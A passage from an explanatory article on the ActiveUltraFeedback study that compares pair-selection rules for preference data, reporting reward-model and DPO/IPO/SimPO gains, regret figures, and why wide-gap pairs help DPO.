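Melikidze and colleagues used each set of pairs to train a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers better responses. They also used each set to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the fine-tuned model on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general response quality (AlpacaEval 2). Both kinds of training began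 from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 0.506 on these four benchmarks and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains.

| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.318 |
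| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuned models, the advantage of wide gaps is large. DRTS gained more than five times as much as DTS, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB were better than 60,000 random ones. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, but the order is the same on the other three benchmarks, where the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.019 for DTS.

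The evidence for wide gaps is weaker for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as random pairs achieved in a single run. These two rules, which favour wide gaps, still beat DTS and MaxMinLCB by about 0.05. On three other sets of prompts, DTS and MaxMinLCB again scored below random pairs for both kinds of model, although the difference was negligible in one case.

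### How the same pairs score on regret

The judge's scores can be used to estimate each rule's regret. MaxMin always includes the best of the 30 responses, and its chosen responses have a mean score of 4.925. Another rule's weak regret per prompt is 4.925 minus the mean score of its chosen responses, and its strong regret is 4.925 minus the mean score of its rejected responses. Its average regret is halfway between the two.

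| Selection rule | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Weak regret | Average regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.864 | 4.683 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| DTS | 4.855 | 4.584 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| DRTS | 4.752 | 1.968 | 0.17 | 1.57 | 2.96 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.705 | 2.113 | 0.22 | 1.52 | 2.81 |
| Random | 4.522 | 3.564 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| InfoMax | 3.666 | 3.156 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.77 |

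DTS and MaxMinLCB do what they were designed to do and have the lowest weak, average and strong regret. Compared with random pairs, DRTS and DeltaUCB have higher average and strong regret but lower weak regret. The pairs DRTS and DeltaUCB choose resemble (A,D) in the four-arm example, which combines the best arm with the worst.

High average regret doesn't by itself make response pairs useful for training. InfoMax had almost the same average regret as DeltaUCB, but its DPO gain was only 0.016, compared with 0.120 for DeltaUCB. DeltaUCB pairs a very good response with a very bad one, while InfoMax tends to pair two mediocre ones. Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax mostly selected smaller, older models because their quality was hard to predict.

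### Why DPO benefits from a wide gap

DPO trains a model to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each pair, let c be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since the start of training, and r the change for the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(λ(c − r))

where σ is the logistic function and λ is again the weight of the penalty. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−λ(c − r)). At the start, c and r are both zero, so this factor is one half for every pair, however large the true difference in quality. DPO doesn't yet treat a wide-gap pair as one whose outcome it can predict.

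A close pair is less useful for two reasons. If the responses are very similar, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other nearly cancel out, and they cancel exactly if the responses are identical. The label is also less reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ by 0.1 in utility, about 52 or 53 annotators in 100 choose the better one. The other labels train the model in the wrong direction, and the correct labels outnumber them by only about 5. At a difference of 3, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by about 90.

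The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback always chose the response with the higher score, so it didn't add random noise of this kind. But its scores can be wrong, and a small error can reverse the order of a close pair. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the result to wide gaps giving a less noisy signal.

They tested how much the bad responses matter by changing the pool of models. With only the 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017, about the same as the gain from DTS with all 30. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090. So the benefit depends on having bad responses available, and the selection rule can't make up for their absence.

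The size of the benefit also depends on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SimPO, the gains on the same four benchmarks were as follows:

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

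DRTS still did best of these five, but with SimPO its lead over random pairs was only 0.015, about the standard deviation between training runs. With IPO, DTS did as well as DeltaUCB. The case for wide gaps is therefore much stronger for DPO than for preference training in general.

### Whether the two results conflict

Pairing very good responses with very bad ones, as DRTS does, can be useful even though such comparisons are wasted in Li and Yan's second example. In that example, the same learner chooses the pairs and learns from the answers, and it already predicts that C will lose. In ActiveUltraFeedback, a reward ensemble chooses the pairs and a different model is fine-tuned on them. The ensemble probably learns little when a response it rated as terrible loses, but the fine-tuned model can still learn a great deal from that comparison because it has not yet learned from any of the pairs.

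DeltaQwen is the clearest evidence for this explanation. It uses no judge, so its labels contain no new information about preferences, yet it had the highest DPO gain on these prompts. For DPO, the value of a pair can come from the two responses themselves. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs did badly, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in always using the same two Qwen models. This result doesn't show that wide gaps are bad for reward models, because DRTS and DeltaUCB had wider gaps without the same problem.

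The two settings also differ in how much one comparison reveals about others. Li and Yan give each response a separate utility, so duels with C reveal almost nothing about whether A is better than B. Real responses share features, so a pair in which one response contains an arithmetic error can teach a model to avoid such errors, which may also help it choose between two fairly good responses. But if two proofs are correct and one is clearer, comparisons with nonsense may never teach the model to prefer the clearer one.

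Wide gaps should also become less useful as training goes on. Once λ(c − r) reaches 3 for a pair, the factor in the update has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, and more pairs like it would have little effect. The model then needs closer comparisons, as in Li and Yan's example. ActiveUltraFeedback doesn't test this, because the 30 models that write the responses don't change during training.

SEA's rule for annotators may suit that later stage better, since it pairs a response that is probably good with an opponent whose result is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty alone also trained a better model than the rule for users, while InfoMax was no better than DTS for DPO. The difference may be due to where the candidates come from. SEA draws all of them from the current model, so even an uncertain pair is likely to be of reasonable quality. InfoMax can choose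 from 30 models and often picks the erratic ones, so the response that DPO learns to prefer may be poor. InfoMax may have done better with reward models because they only have to tell the two responses apart.

The regret of these pairs matters when a company collects its training data from live users. With DRTS, every user would see a response with an average score of about 2 out of 5 next to a good one. With DTS, both responses would score above 4.5, but the data would be much less useful for DPO. The company could instead show users the DTS pairs and pay annotators to compare the DRTS pairs.
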